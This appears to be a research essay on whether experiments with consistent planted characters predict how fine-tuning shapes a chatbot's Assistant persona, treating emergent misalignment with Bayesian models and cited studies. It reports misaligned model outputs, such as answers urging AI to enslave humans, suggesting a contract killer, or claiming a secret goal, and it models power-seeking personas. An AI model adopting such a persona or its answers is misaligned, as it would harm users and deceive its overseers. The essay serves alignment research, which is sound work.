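# Do Experiments with Consistent Planted Characters Predict How Fine-Tuning Acts on the Blurred Characters of Web Text?

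## What planted characters are and how web text differs

A planted character is one that researchers invent and write into a language model's training text to see what the model does with it. Because they chose the character's traits, they know the right answers when they test whether the model has taken it on. Ordinary training text provides no such answers, because it comes largely from the web, where novelists, reporters and forum users describe robots, villains and helpful assistants without agreeing on what any of them is like. Researchers use planted characters to study how further training changes a chatbot's personality, but the chatbots people use were trained mostly on ordinary text.

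### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, produces a base model. Developers run the program over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, or internal numbers, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, pretrained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens from about 500 million documents. Some developers add midtraining, which is more next-token training on selected documents at the end of pretraining or shortly after it.

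Characters enter this procedure even if nobody plants them, because text has authors and a program that can infer who is speaking will predict the next word better. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) used a toy encyclopedia to show that a network can learn separate authors from a corpus that contradicts itself. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles without labelling the author, then had it write its own. Of these, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% a B-author and 36% only an O-author, close to the even split in the training data. A simple linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type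 with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state by hand to the average for A-articles, the network produced A-propositions 89% of the time.

Minder and colleagues similarly define a persona as the characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker, such as traits, values and style. Behaviour may vary within a persona: someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, provided that the persona and the situation together predict what the person will write.

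A base model only continues documents. To get answers from it, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model continue the Assistant's side. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this works to some extent without further training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did it by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Fine-tuning makes the arrangement permanent. Developers train the model on a smaller dataset, often of prompts and replies, adjusting its parameters until the replies they prefer become the probable ones. Minder and colleagues used 300,000 short conversations for this step, compared with half a billion documents in pretraining. The Assistant is the character whose replies the model produces, not the program that produces them.

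### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah published their hypothesis in February 2026 on a research blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their first claim is that during pretraining a model learns to simulate a wide range of personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Their second is that later training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and that chatbot users are mostly dealing with that persona. They don't claim the idea is original, and list Andreas, the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist, Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, and Byrnes among those who had discussed it since 2022.

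Under the hypothesis, training on an example, made up of a prompt and a reply, should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. This rule can also be stated exactly as a calculation with probabilities. Training on direct statements about the Assistant should have a similar effect, since they are also evidence of what it is like. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment with a very simple planted character, in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although they had never trained it on examples of doing so.

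"Selection" may be too simple a word for what fine-tuning does to a model pretrained on web text. Minder and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and that the result may be a patchwork with values nobody intended. If they are right, pretraining on the web does not leave a finished character for fine-tuning to pick up, whereas planting a character does.

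There is decent evidence that at least some components of characters form early in pretraining. *Persona vectors* are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits, and researchers can strengthen or weaken a trait by pushing the activations along them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and showed that they still largely worked after assistant training. However, the study covered only four traits, and a whole character involves much more than a direction for one trait.

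Models do sometimes seem to reproduce whole characters from their pretraining text. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of runaway AIs in takeover stories. The researchers find it extremely implausible that assistant training rewarded this goal, and attribute it to AI characters in the pretraining text. They worry that many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are bad role models. The example is weaker evidence than it might be, because the researchers' opening words already implied that the model had a secret goal, and the model only had to complete the phrase.

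How much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant persona explains is something Marks and colleagues leave open. They set out a range of views:

- On the "shoggoth" view, which takes its name from a tentacled monster, the model underneath has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulation engine and anything goal-directed in its output belongs to a simulated persona.
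- The "router" view lies in between. Fine-tuning might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for instance towards whichever one keeps users talking, even though no single persona has that aim.

Their evidence does not settle the matter. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability exercise and a request for help with mass poisoning. It chose the side of the coin that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model typically stayed near even odds across many variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written as the user. Advocates of any of the three views can explain that result. But if something like a router governs part of a model's behaviour, no experiment on characters, planted or otherwise, will predict that part.

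### Emergent misalignment

Much of the interest in personas concerns emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, then asked it about other things. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% from the original model, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the version published in *Nature*. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a contract killer.

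The size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, while the 48 questions they had registered in advance gave 6%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the figure rises to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tried showed it in both training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in all four models tested. These results are broadly compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein's two positive cases both had more than 200 billion parameters, as did both open models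 in the other study, including a Qwen model that appears in both. The effect is real in large models but inconsistent in smaller ones.

Marks and colleagues explain it with their rule. A programmer who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be, for example, malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. The best support for this is that when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, presumably because the code then shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, add evidence from the model's activations. They repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found several "misaligned persona" features, which are directions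 in the activations that correspond to bad characters. Strengthening one of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

The explanation is still easier to give after the fact than before it, because nobody had measured beforehand which characters the web associates with bad code, or how strongly. Many people write insecure code because they are hurried or badly taught, not because they wish anyone harm, so the same explanation would have fit if GPT-4o had merely become sloppy. The character that emerges also varies. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad examples. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers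 and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as well-behaved AI systems. Planting a character avoids the problem of unmeasured associations because the experimenter chooses the associations, but this makes the training text unlike the web.

### Two small corpora

Suppose an experimenter writes twenty documents about Tamsin, a fictional chatbot that works for a ferry company. They include a press release, a page from the staff manual, an interview with an engineer and a passenger's complaint. In all twenty, Tamsin writes short sentences, never guesses at a sailing time, admits mistakes at once, and ends every reply with the state of the tide. The experimenter trains a model on these documents, then fine-tunes it on a few replies that end with the state of the tide but show none of Tamsin's other habits. If the model also stops guessing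 at sailing times, it has very probably taken on the whole character, because only Tamsin connects the two habits.

Twenty texts from the web might portray AI in many different ways. In a children's story, a loyal household robot gives up its last battery for the family. In a film, a ship's computer murders the crew while speaking calmly and courteously, and people on a forum argue over whether it was evil or had bad orders. Someone reviews a smart speaker that cannot turn off the kitchen light. A cartoon android gets all the best jokes. Several news stories discuss "AI" without making clear which AI they mean. If an experimenter fine-tunes a model on calm, courteous replies to see what else changes, it is hard even to say what the right answer would be, since the loyal robot and the murderous computer are both courteous.

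These corpora differ in four ways, and a researcher could vary each of them separately.

One is consistency within a character, or how far the texts about a character agree on its traits. Tamsin's documents agree completely. The "AI" of the web texts is a diffuse archetype, a type that many texts portray with partly conflicting traits. It has no stable values, so it doesn't count as a persona under Minder and colleagues' definition. But the model's picture of it need not be blurred. In Andreas's encyclopedia, the contradictions were between articles, and the network distinguished the articles' authors quite well. A model might likewise learn the servant, the computer and the android as distinct, sharply defined characters, and only a reader who lumps them together would see a blur.

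Characters can overlap even when each is perfectly consistent, because they can share traits. An article in Andreas's encyclopedia that opens with three A-propositions could come from an A-author or from an O-author, who also believes those three. Courtesy is a similarly ambiguous clue in the web texts, whereas the tide points only to Tamsin. Overlap may also cause traits to spread from one character to another. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on stories about human characters can give the Assistant those characters' traits, even though the stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant's traits.

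Planted characters and web text also differ in how clear it is whom a text describes. Tamsin has a name, and an experimenter can tell the model to answer as Tamsin, just as Berglund and colleagues did with Pangolin. Film scripts about murderous computers aren't labeled as descriptions of future chatbots. Any link between the two has to depend on something they share, such as being an AI, and even that category is loose. Marks and colleagues mention that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Evidently the Assistant draws on texts about humans too.

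The last difference is the volume of rival text, of which the Tamsin corpus has none. In a real model, planted documents compete with everything else the model learned in pretraining, and planted text is a small share of the total even when researchers go to great lengths to add it. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections by a planted persona into some 51 million pretraining documents, about 10% of the total, but the reflections made up only about 0.55% of the training tokens.

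An experiment like the Tamsin corpus makes all four as favourable as possible, so its success could depend on any of them. Does fine-tuning's effect on a character like Tamsin predict its effect on the servant, the murderer, the dull product and the comic sidekick? If it does so only partly, which of the four differences is responsible?

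## What selection among characters predicts when they are distinct and when they overlap

Marks and colleagues propose that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would have written it. This is Bayes' theorem in words, and we can use the theorem to calculate how far a trait should spread. The result depends heavily on how much the characters resemble each other.

### Bayes' rule over characters

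Suppose a model's picture of the Assistant is a list of possible characters, each with a weight. The weight of character c before fine-tuning is its prior, P(c). Each character also has some probability of giving reply y to prompt x, written p(y | x, c). With two characters, a villain V and a helper H, one training example changes the odds between them like this:

P(V | x, y) / P(H | x, y) = [P(V) / P(H)] × [p(y | x, V) / p(y | x, H)]

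The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, and each further example multiplies the odds by its own ratio. Some traits never appear in the training data, such as seeking power in a dataset about code. To predict how often the model will show one, average the characters' own rates over their posterior weights:

P(power-seeking) = Σ P(c | examples) × p(power-seeking | c)

The prompt also affects this ratio. When the prompt asks for insecure code, a helper is about as likely to write it as a villain is, so the ratio is close to 1 and training on such examples doesn't make the model broadly misaligned.

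The mathematics comes from work on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume that each pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that governs which tokens tend to follow which. A model that perfectly fits such a corpus predicts the next token by averaging over concepts, with weights that depend on the prompt. If the prompt contains n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes by a factor of exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. When r is negative, the factor shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the average collapses onto one concept. Xie and colleagues describe this as selecting the concept.

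An author can serve as a concept, as in Andreas's contradictory encyclopedia. Suppose the encyclopedia has equal numbers of A-propositions and B-propositions, with no proposition in both sets. An A-author always writes A-propositions and an O-author does so half the time, so each A-proposition doubles the odds that the author is an A-author rather than an O-author. After five propositions, one in sixteen O-articles still contains only A-propositions or only B-propositions by chance. A perfect Bayesian reader would therefore identify the author's type correctly about 97.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the readout of Andreas's network did.

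The match is exact only under the ideal conditions described in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). Each training sequence must be generated by first drawing a hidden rule and then drawing the sequence from that rule, and data, network capacity and optimisation must all be unlimited. Real networks only approximate this, and Baker and colleagues worked with very simple synthetic processes.

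All of this concerns a model reading a prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. Marks and colleagues describe a "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, in which training examples act as evidence and add weight to the hypotheses that predicted them. They think this view is somewhat too strong, but it makes the most definite predictions of any version of persona selection.

### Three cases

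The probabilities below are illustrative.

In a simple case with two distinct characters, a villain has a prior of 1% and a helper has the rest. The villain has a 0.9 probability each of writing bad code and seeking power, while the helper has a 0.01 probability of each. The prior odds of the villain are 1 to 99, and every example of bad code multiplies them by 90. One example makes the odds nearly even. Two make them about 82 to 1, which raises the villain's probability to 99%. The Assistant's predicted rate of power-seeking therefore rises from 2% to 89%, even though both examples were only about code.

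When the characters overlap, the villain still has a prior of 1%, but it writes bad code with probability 0.5 and the helper does so with probability 0.3. The probabilities for power-seeking are the same. Each example of bad code now multiplies the odds by only 5/3, so it takes nine examples to make the two equally likely and about eighteen to bring the villain to 99%. The villain is then as dominant as before, but power-seeking has risen only from 30% to 50%. More data makes up for the slow start, but it can't raise power-seeking above 50%, because this villain seeks power only half the time.

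The figure of eighteen applies when every example shows bad code, as in the datasets researchers use to produce emergent misalignment. If they trained on the overlapping villain's ordinary output instead, half of it would be sound code, which is evidence for the helper, so reaching 99% would take roughly a hundred examples.

In the last case, a careless coder and a tyrant each have a prior of 1%, and the helper has the remaining 98%. The coder and the tyrant both write bad code with probability 0.9, but the coder seeks power with probability 0.01 and the tyrant with probability 0.9. Two or three examples of bad code are enough to rule out the helper. The likelihood ratio between the coder and the tyrant is always 0.9/0.9, or 1, so more examples don't change their relative weights. Each ends with half the weight, and the probability of power-seeking settles at (0.01 + 0.9)/2, or about 46%.

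| Case | Examples of bad code | Weight of the villain or tyrant | Predicted power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 0 | 1% | 2% |
| Distinct | 1 | 48% | 43% |
| Distinct | 2 | 99% | 89% |
| Overlapping | 0 | 1% | 30% |
| Overlapping | 2 | 3% | 31% |
| Overlapping | 9 | 50% | 40% |
| Overlapping | 18 | 99% | 50% |
| Undecidable | 0 | 1% | 2% |
| Undecidable | 2 | 50% | 45% |
| Undecidable | 18 | 50% | 46% |

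In the undecidable case, the ratio of the two priors determines the outcome. Power-seeking settles at 10% with nine careless coders for every tyrant, at 81% with nine tyrants for every coder, and at 2% with ninety-nine coders for every tyrant. Since power-seeking also started at 2% in the last case, a researcher would conclude that training on bad code affects only code.

Bad code carries no information about that ratio, so the ratio has to come from pretraining. An experimenter who plants characters can set it, or can leave out the careless coder. In web text, it depends on how often careless coders appear relative to scheming machines, and on how strongly the chat format evokes each.

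Xie and colleagues find that when the examples can't separate two concepts, confusing them adds little error because the concepts make similar predictions, and this error shrinks as the examples get longer. But in their setting the test question is of the same kind as the examples. Emergent misalignment is about questions on subjects that the training examples don't cover, such as power, where the coder and the tyrant differ even though they make identical predictions about code.

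A single training example of the character turning down an offer of power would help distinguish the coder from the tyrant, which even a million examples of bad code can't do. The coder would turn down the offer with probability 0.99 and the tyrant with probability 0.1, so the tyrant's weight would fall from 50% to 9%, and the probability of power-seeking would fall from 46% to 9%.

### How well the assumptions hold

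The calculation assumes that the right character is already on the list. Xie and colleagues make the same assumption about concepts. In their simulations, they trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. The networks could infer those five concepts from a prompt, and did so better with more and longer examples, but they failed on prompts from five new concepts. If fine-tuning worked in the same way, it could never produce a character that pretraining hadn't supplied, so it couldn't produce the patchwork Assistant that Minder and colleagues suspect.

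*R²A* (2026) replaces the finite list of characters with a continuous persona state, and the sum with an integral. A diffuse archetype is then a range of similar characters. If trait scores across all the characters follow a joint normal distribution, evidence that raises the estimate of one trait by one standard deviation raises the estimate of another by ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between the two traits. Fine-tuning on bad code could therefore increase power-seeking even if no text on the web contained a clear villain, as long as writing bad code and seeking power are positively correlated across characters. The effect would be modest if the correlation were modest.

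Multiplying the ratios also treats every example as independent evidence, which is implausible for the 6,000 similar coding examples that Betley and colleagues used. A likelihood ratio of just 1.0015 per example would raise a villain's probability from 1% to 99% over that many examples. Read literally, the formula predicts that whichever character writes insecure code even slightly more readily than the others will dominate completely. But GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time after this training. The formula is compatible with three possible explanations: the dominant character may be misaligned only that often, several characters may remain tied, or 6,000 examples from one source may amount to far fewer independent observations.

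Independent evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. When Xie and colleagues tested sets of four examples in all 24 possible orders, accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders of the same set, even though the synthetic corpus matched their theory. Evidence also suggests that large models don't follow strict Bayesian updating. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study from the same year which found that these models violate the martingale property, which requires that a Bayesian forecast not drift, on average, as the forecaster updates on data drawn from its own predictions.

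Those results concern prompts. Whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in fine-tuning, behaves like Bayes' rule is a further matter. A toy network shows where the two agree. Give it one adjustable score per character, and convert the scores into weights with the usual softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to 1. The slope of an example's log-probability with respect to a character's score is then:

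(the character's posterior weight after the example) − (its current weight)

Each training step therefore raises exactly the characters that Bayes' rule would raise. But the steps shrink toward zero once the network predicts the training replies well, whereas Bayesian updating continues as evidence accumulates. When two characters explain an example equally well, the more common one also gets the bigger step. If the careless coder starts at 1.8% and the tyrant at 0.2%, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio at nine to one and puts power-seeking at 10%. Small gradient steps push the ratio past a hundred to one, and power-seeking ends up between 1% and 2%. Real networks don't store a list of scores, but it seems quite possible that the training procedure matters as much as the corpus when characters explain the examples equally well.

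Fine-tuning may also alter the characters themselves. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning networks on synthetic text of the kind Xie and colleagues designed, then fitting a Bayesian formula to their behaviour. Both the weights on the concepts and how the networks modelled each concept changed, and the weights changed much more slowly in the larger networks. This result depends on the formula describing the networks well, and a plain logistic curve fitted slightly better. If the result carries over to characters, training on bad code would partly turn the helper into a helper who writes bad code but need not want power.

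Marks and colleagues give their own reasons for calling pure conditioning too strong. When they give Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of instructions for making anthrax, it changes the subject, even though the text isn't a dialogue and the Assistant has no part in it. Evidence about the Assistant's character shouldn't affect how such a document continues. They also cite studies that found a small number of internal features, under 1% in one case, that exist only after assistant training.

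### Traits that shift without a character

On a rival view, fine-tuning moves the model along directions that correspond to general traits rather than selecting a character, so the model becomes somewhat more callous or more flattering without becoming anyone in particular. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) states that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the model's activations, and that if b = αv, where v is an existing persona direction such as "evil", this is the same operation as steering, in which researchers add the vector by hand. On this account, training on insecure code pushes the model along the "evil" direction because one broad shift fits the examples more efficiently than learning to write insecure code specifically.

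Andreas discusses an early precedent from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive. When they fixed the neuron at a high or low value, the sentiment of the network's own reviews changed to match. A position on one scale was enough to control sentiment, without a list of distinct reviewers to choose from.

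Measurements of several traits at once don't necessarily favour either view. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human answers moved a model towards impoliteness by 2.4 standard deviations, apathy by 2.1, humour by 1.6 and evil by 1.5. This could be four traits shifting by different amounts or a single character, perhaps a bored forum regular who likes to joke. The trait names are also only labels for directions in the model, so "evil" may overstate what changed.

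*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a similar disagreement. Under what Nadaf calls the inference account, bad examples are evidence about who produced them. Under the accumulation account, the broad change is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the directions that help with the narrow task also happen to govern unrelated behaviour. Nadaf looked for a shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open 14-billion-parameter model, by running identical responses through it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subject areas, and these sets overlapped 657 times more than random ones would.

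Adding growing doses of the shared directions to the original model raised the misalignment rate from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Random directions had no such effect. This smooth rise could come from strengthening a trait or from selecting a character. If each dose adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a villain, the villain's weight follows an S-shaped curve from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the misalignment rate rises with it.

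### Where the predictions differ

The views differ on how the rates of two behaviours are related. With two fixed characters, each rate is a straight-line function of the villain's weight, so plotting one rate against the other also gives a straight line. A shifting trait gives a curve. Suppose fine-tuning sets a single number s for how reckless the model is, and the model answers a question unsafely whenever s exceeds that question's threshold. If the thresholds in field d follow a normal distribution with mean μ_d and standard deviation σ_d, the unsafe rate in that field is Φ((s − μ_d)/σ_d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As s changes, the raw rates in two fields trace a curve, which becomes a straight line when Φ⁻¹ is applied to both rates.

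Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a straight line of this transformed kind. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one field, such as medicine, while varying the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. They then measured the same trait in other fields and fitted:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

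In Mukherjee and colleagues' main comparison, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs of fields. It also predicted results for models they had left out of the fit with some success, though considerably more for sycophancy than for unsafe advice. The result fits a shifting trait fairly well. It doesn't rule out selection, because they don't compare the two curves, which can lie close together over a limited range of rates. A mixture of many characters could also bend the line.

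Their experiments on separate layers are harder for selection to explain. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and they sometimes trained only the first three or the last three. After training on unsafe medical advice, the slope β for do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. Once a model had learned the medical behaviour well, training the last layers spread less of it to other topics than training the first. If fine-tuning only changed the weights of two fixed characters, the medical rate would determine the do-it-yourself rate whichever layers were trained. Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost completely with either set of layers.

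Selection also predicts that answers within a conversation will be consistent. In the undecidable case, a power-seeking rate of 46% means that the speaker is a tyrant in about half of all conversations. As Andreas explains, a language model doesn't start with one speaker's beliefs fixed, and each word it samples narrows down who is speaking. After a power-seeking answer, the speaker is almost certainly the tyrant, and the answer at the next opportunity is power-seeking 89% of the time, compared with 9% after an answer that wasn't power-seeking. If every conversation had the trait at the same level, both figures would be 46%.

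This test is less clear-cut than it sounds, because one bad answer might strengthen a shifting trait and make the next bad answer more likely. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that examples in a prompt can strengthen persona vectors. A more informative test would be whether several otherwise unrelated habits of the tyrant appear and disappear together.

If fine-tuning works by selecting among characters, varied evidence should have more effect than repeated evidence. Bad medical advice might come from a quack who is decent in other respects, but someone who gives bad advice on medicine, money, sport and code is probably bad in general. Nadaf tested this by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields, and got mixed results. The spread-out data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained updates did, but the difference changed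 sign when the measure also included changes in the probability of aligned answers. A judge model rated 26.9% of answers misaligned after training on all four fields, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but this gap could be due to chance.

The purpose of the code also did not have the expected effect when Nadaf compared unexplained insecure code with the same code presented as material for a security course. The first training step did lean slightly further towards misalignment for the unexplained code. By the end of training, though, the models trained on it gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5–8.0%. The comparison used only one model, and insecure code barely made it misaligned, so the test had little chance of showing the difference that researchers found in GPT-4o.

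A planted character such as Tamsin, the ferry company's chatbot, allows a clearer test than any of these, because no general direction for caution or callousness would connect the tide with sailing times. Such a direction could spread bad code and power-seeking together even if the model had never learned a character who combined them.

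## Small models trained from scratch on designed corpora

Researchers can write an artificial corpus and train a small network on nothing else. This lets them choose which characters the network is trained on and change how those characters relate to each other, which they can't do with the web. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) used this method to test whether a model groups its sources into types.

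### Arithmetic with truthful and untruthful agents

Joshi and colleagues first fine-tuned an existing chatbot, Alpaca, on true answers to questions that invite misconceptions, such as whether blood type affects personality. According to an automated judge, its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions of this kind rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered the rate to 10%, and training on ordinary question-answering data did not raise it. They suggest that the model had already learned a "truthful persona" from sources like Wikipedia and scientific journals, which share a formal style, and that fine-tuning moved the Assistant towards it. Another possible explanation they mention is that "no" is often the right answer in this test. On a separate set of misconceptions, the rate rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. They could not remove truthful sources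 from Alpaca's pretraining to see whether the effect disappeared, so they built corpora with and without a truthful persona.

Each line of these corpora gives an agent's name, two numbers joined by an invented operator, and the agent's answer. Every operator has two definitions, which the researchers call true and false. For example, the true definition of one operator adds the first digit of x + 4 to the first digit of 2y, while the false definition adds the last digit of 2y to the first two digits of x. Neither definition is true in the ordinary sense, so a "truthful" agent is one who uses the definitions labeled true. This makes the experiment more useful for studying characters, because it is about which agents share habits. The agents are slightly inconsistent, since a truthful agent uses the true definition with a probability above 0.8 and an untruthful one with a probability below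 0.2.

In the main test, a four-layer network learned from seven agents, A to G, and four operators. In one corpus, A and B were truthful on all four operators and C was untruthful on all four. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, in different combinations, so none of them was consistently truthful or untruthful. D to G were the same in both corpora and never used the fourth operator during training. D was untruthful on the other three, G was truthful on all three, and E and F were mixed. Joshi and colleagues then measured the probability the network gave to the true answer when D to G used the fourth operator.

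When the corpus included a truthful persona, the network predicted true answers for G and false answers for D, and the four training runs largely agreed. Without one, the probability of the true answer was close to 0 in some runs and close to 1 in others. Bayes' rule over characters explains the difference reasonably well. When A and B are truthful throughout, G's three known habits identify it as the same kind of character, which determines its fourth habit. In the other corpus, G resembles no other character, so its known habits leave the fourth uncertain.

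These networks went to one extreme or the other on undecided cases, where a strict Bayesian would give an intermediate probability. Gradient descent might be turning a small initial advantage into a large one. However, the researchers drew new operator definitions for each run, so each network may instead have learned whichever definition was easier to compute. Four runs are too few to tell, but they do show that an average over runs can be misleading, since a figure near 50% could come from networks that all gave intermediate probabilities or from a mix of networks at opposite extremes.

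Joshi and colleagues also trained a linear readout to predict from the network's internal state whether its next answer would be truthful. They used four agents and between 8 and 20 operators, trained the readout on half of the operators and tested it on the rest. At every number of operators tested, the readout worked better when two agents were truthful on all operators and two on none than when each agent was truthful on a different quarter of them. This comparison is less clean than the main test because half of the agent–operator pairs are truthful in the first corpus and only a quarter in the second, and they scored the readout with F1, which is sensitive to that proportion.

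The networks also seem to have computed both the true and the false answer before outputting one. In the model trained with a truthful persona, linear readouts of the last layer recovered the true answer to the fourth operator 92–100% of the time and the false answer 79–96% of the time, depending on the agent. They recovered the answers to unrelated operators 24–48% of the time. Joshi and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, but point out that they could explain why fine-tuning makes models more truthful so easily, since it would only have to change which answer the model outputs.

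Individual agents are about equally consistent in both corpora, but in only one of them does an agent's habit on one operator predict its habits on the others. In web text, the strength of such correlations, for instance between writing bad code and seeking power, presumably lies between these two extremes, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that real truthful sources don't agree on every fact. They tested only the extremes, so the experiment does not show how strong a correlation has to be before a network generalises from it.

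### Random errors against one false rule

The untruthful agents all made the same mistakes, whereas people on the web tend to be wrong in different ways. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares these two kinds of error. It studies answers rather than characters, and its corpora have no named speakers. The comparison is still relevant because scattered errors resemble the conflicting portrayals that make up a diffuse archetype, and a single false rule resembles a planted character.

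The main corpora contain 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the random version, the wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the consistent version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov then calculated how much of the probability the correct solution received:

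share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution]

The correct and wrong versions are equally common, so a model that reproduces training frequencies scores 50%. "Pair accuracy" in the table, the more usual measure, is how often the model prefers the correct solution to one particular wrong solution.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, consistent rule |
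|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution has a modest advantage over random errors and none over the consistent rule. The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get more probability, so the 48.8% does not mean that the model favoured the false rule. The figure rises to 49.3% when the lengths match. In the smaller models, the correct solution's low shares against random errors are partly an artefact of model size, because very small models spread probability over wrong solutions absent from their training data. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on a related corpus without any errors, the correct solution received only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million parameters.

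*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a classifier, whose accuracy dropped sharply after systematic mislabelling but not after random mislabelling. Systematic errors all push the parameters in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel out as random errors do.

A false rule can lose to the correct answer even when it is consistent. In another of Krestnikov's corpora, a single rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, and models of every size preferred the correct answer, with the 86-million-parameter model doing so in 55.6% of pairs. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The preference also depends on how many of the solutions follow the false rule. When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, a 3.5-million-parameter model preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, the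 model preferred it in 90%.

### How splitting inflates pairwise scores

The table's two measures for random errors differ because a wrong solution can take many forms, twelve on average. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct and that the other half contain one of twelve equally likely errors. It assigns a probability of 50% to the correct solution and about 4.2% to each wrong one. The correct solution then wins every pairwise comparison because it is twelve times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the model is no more likely to be right than wrong.

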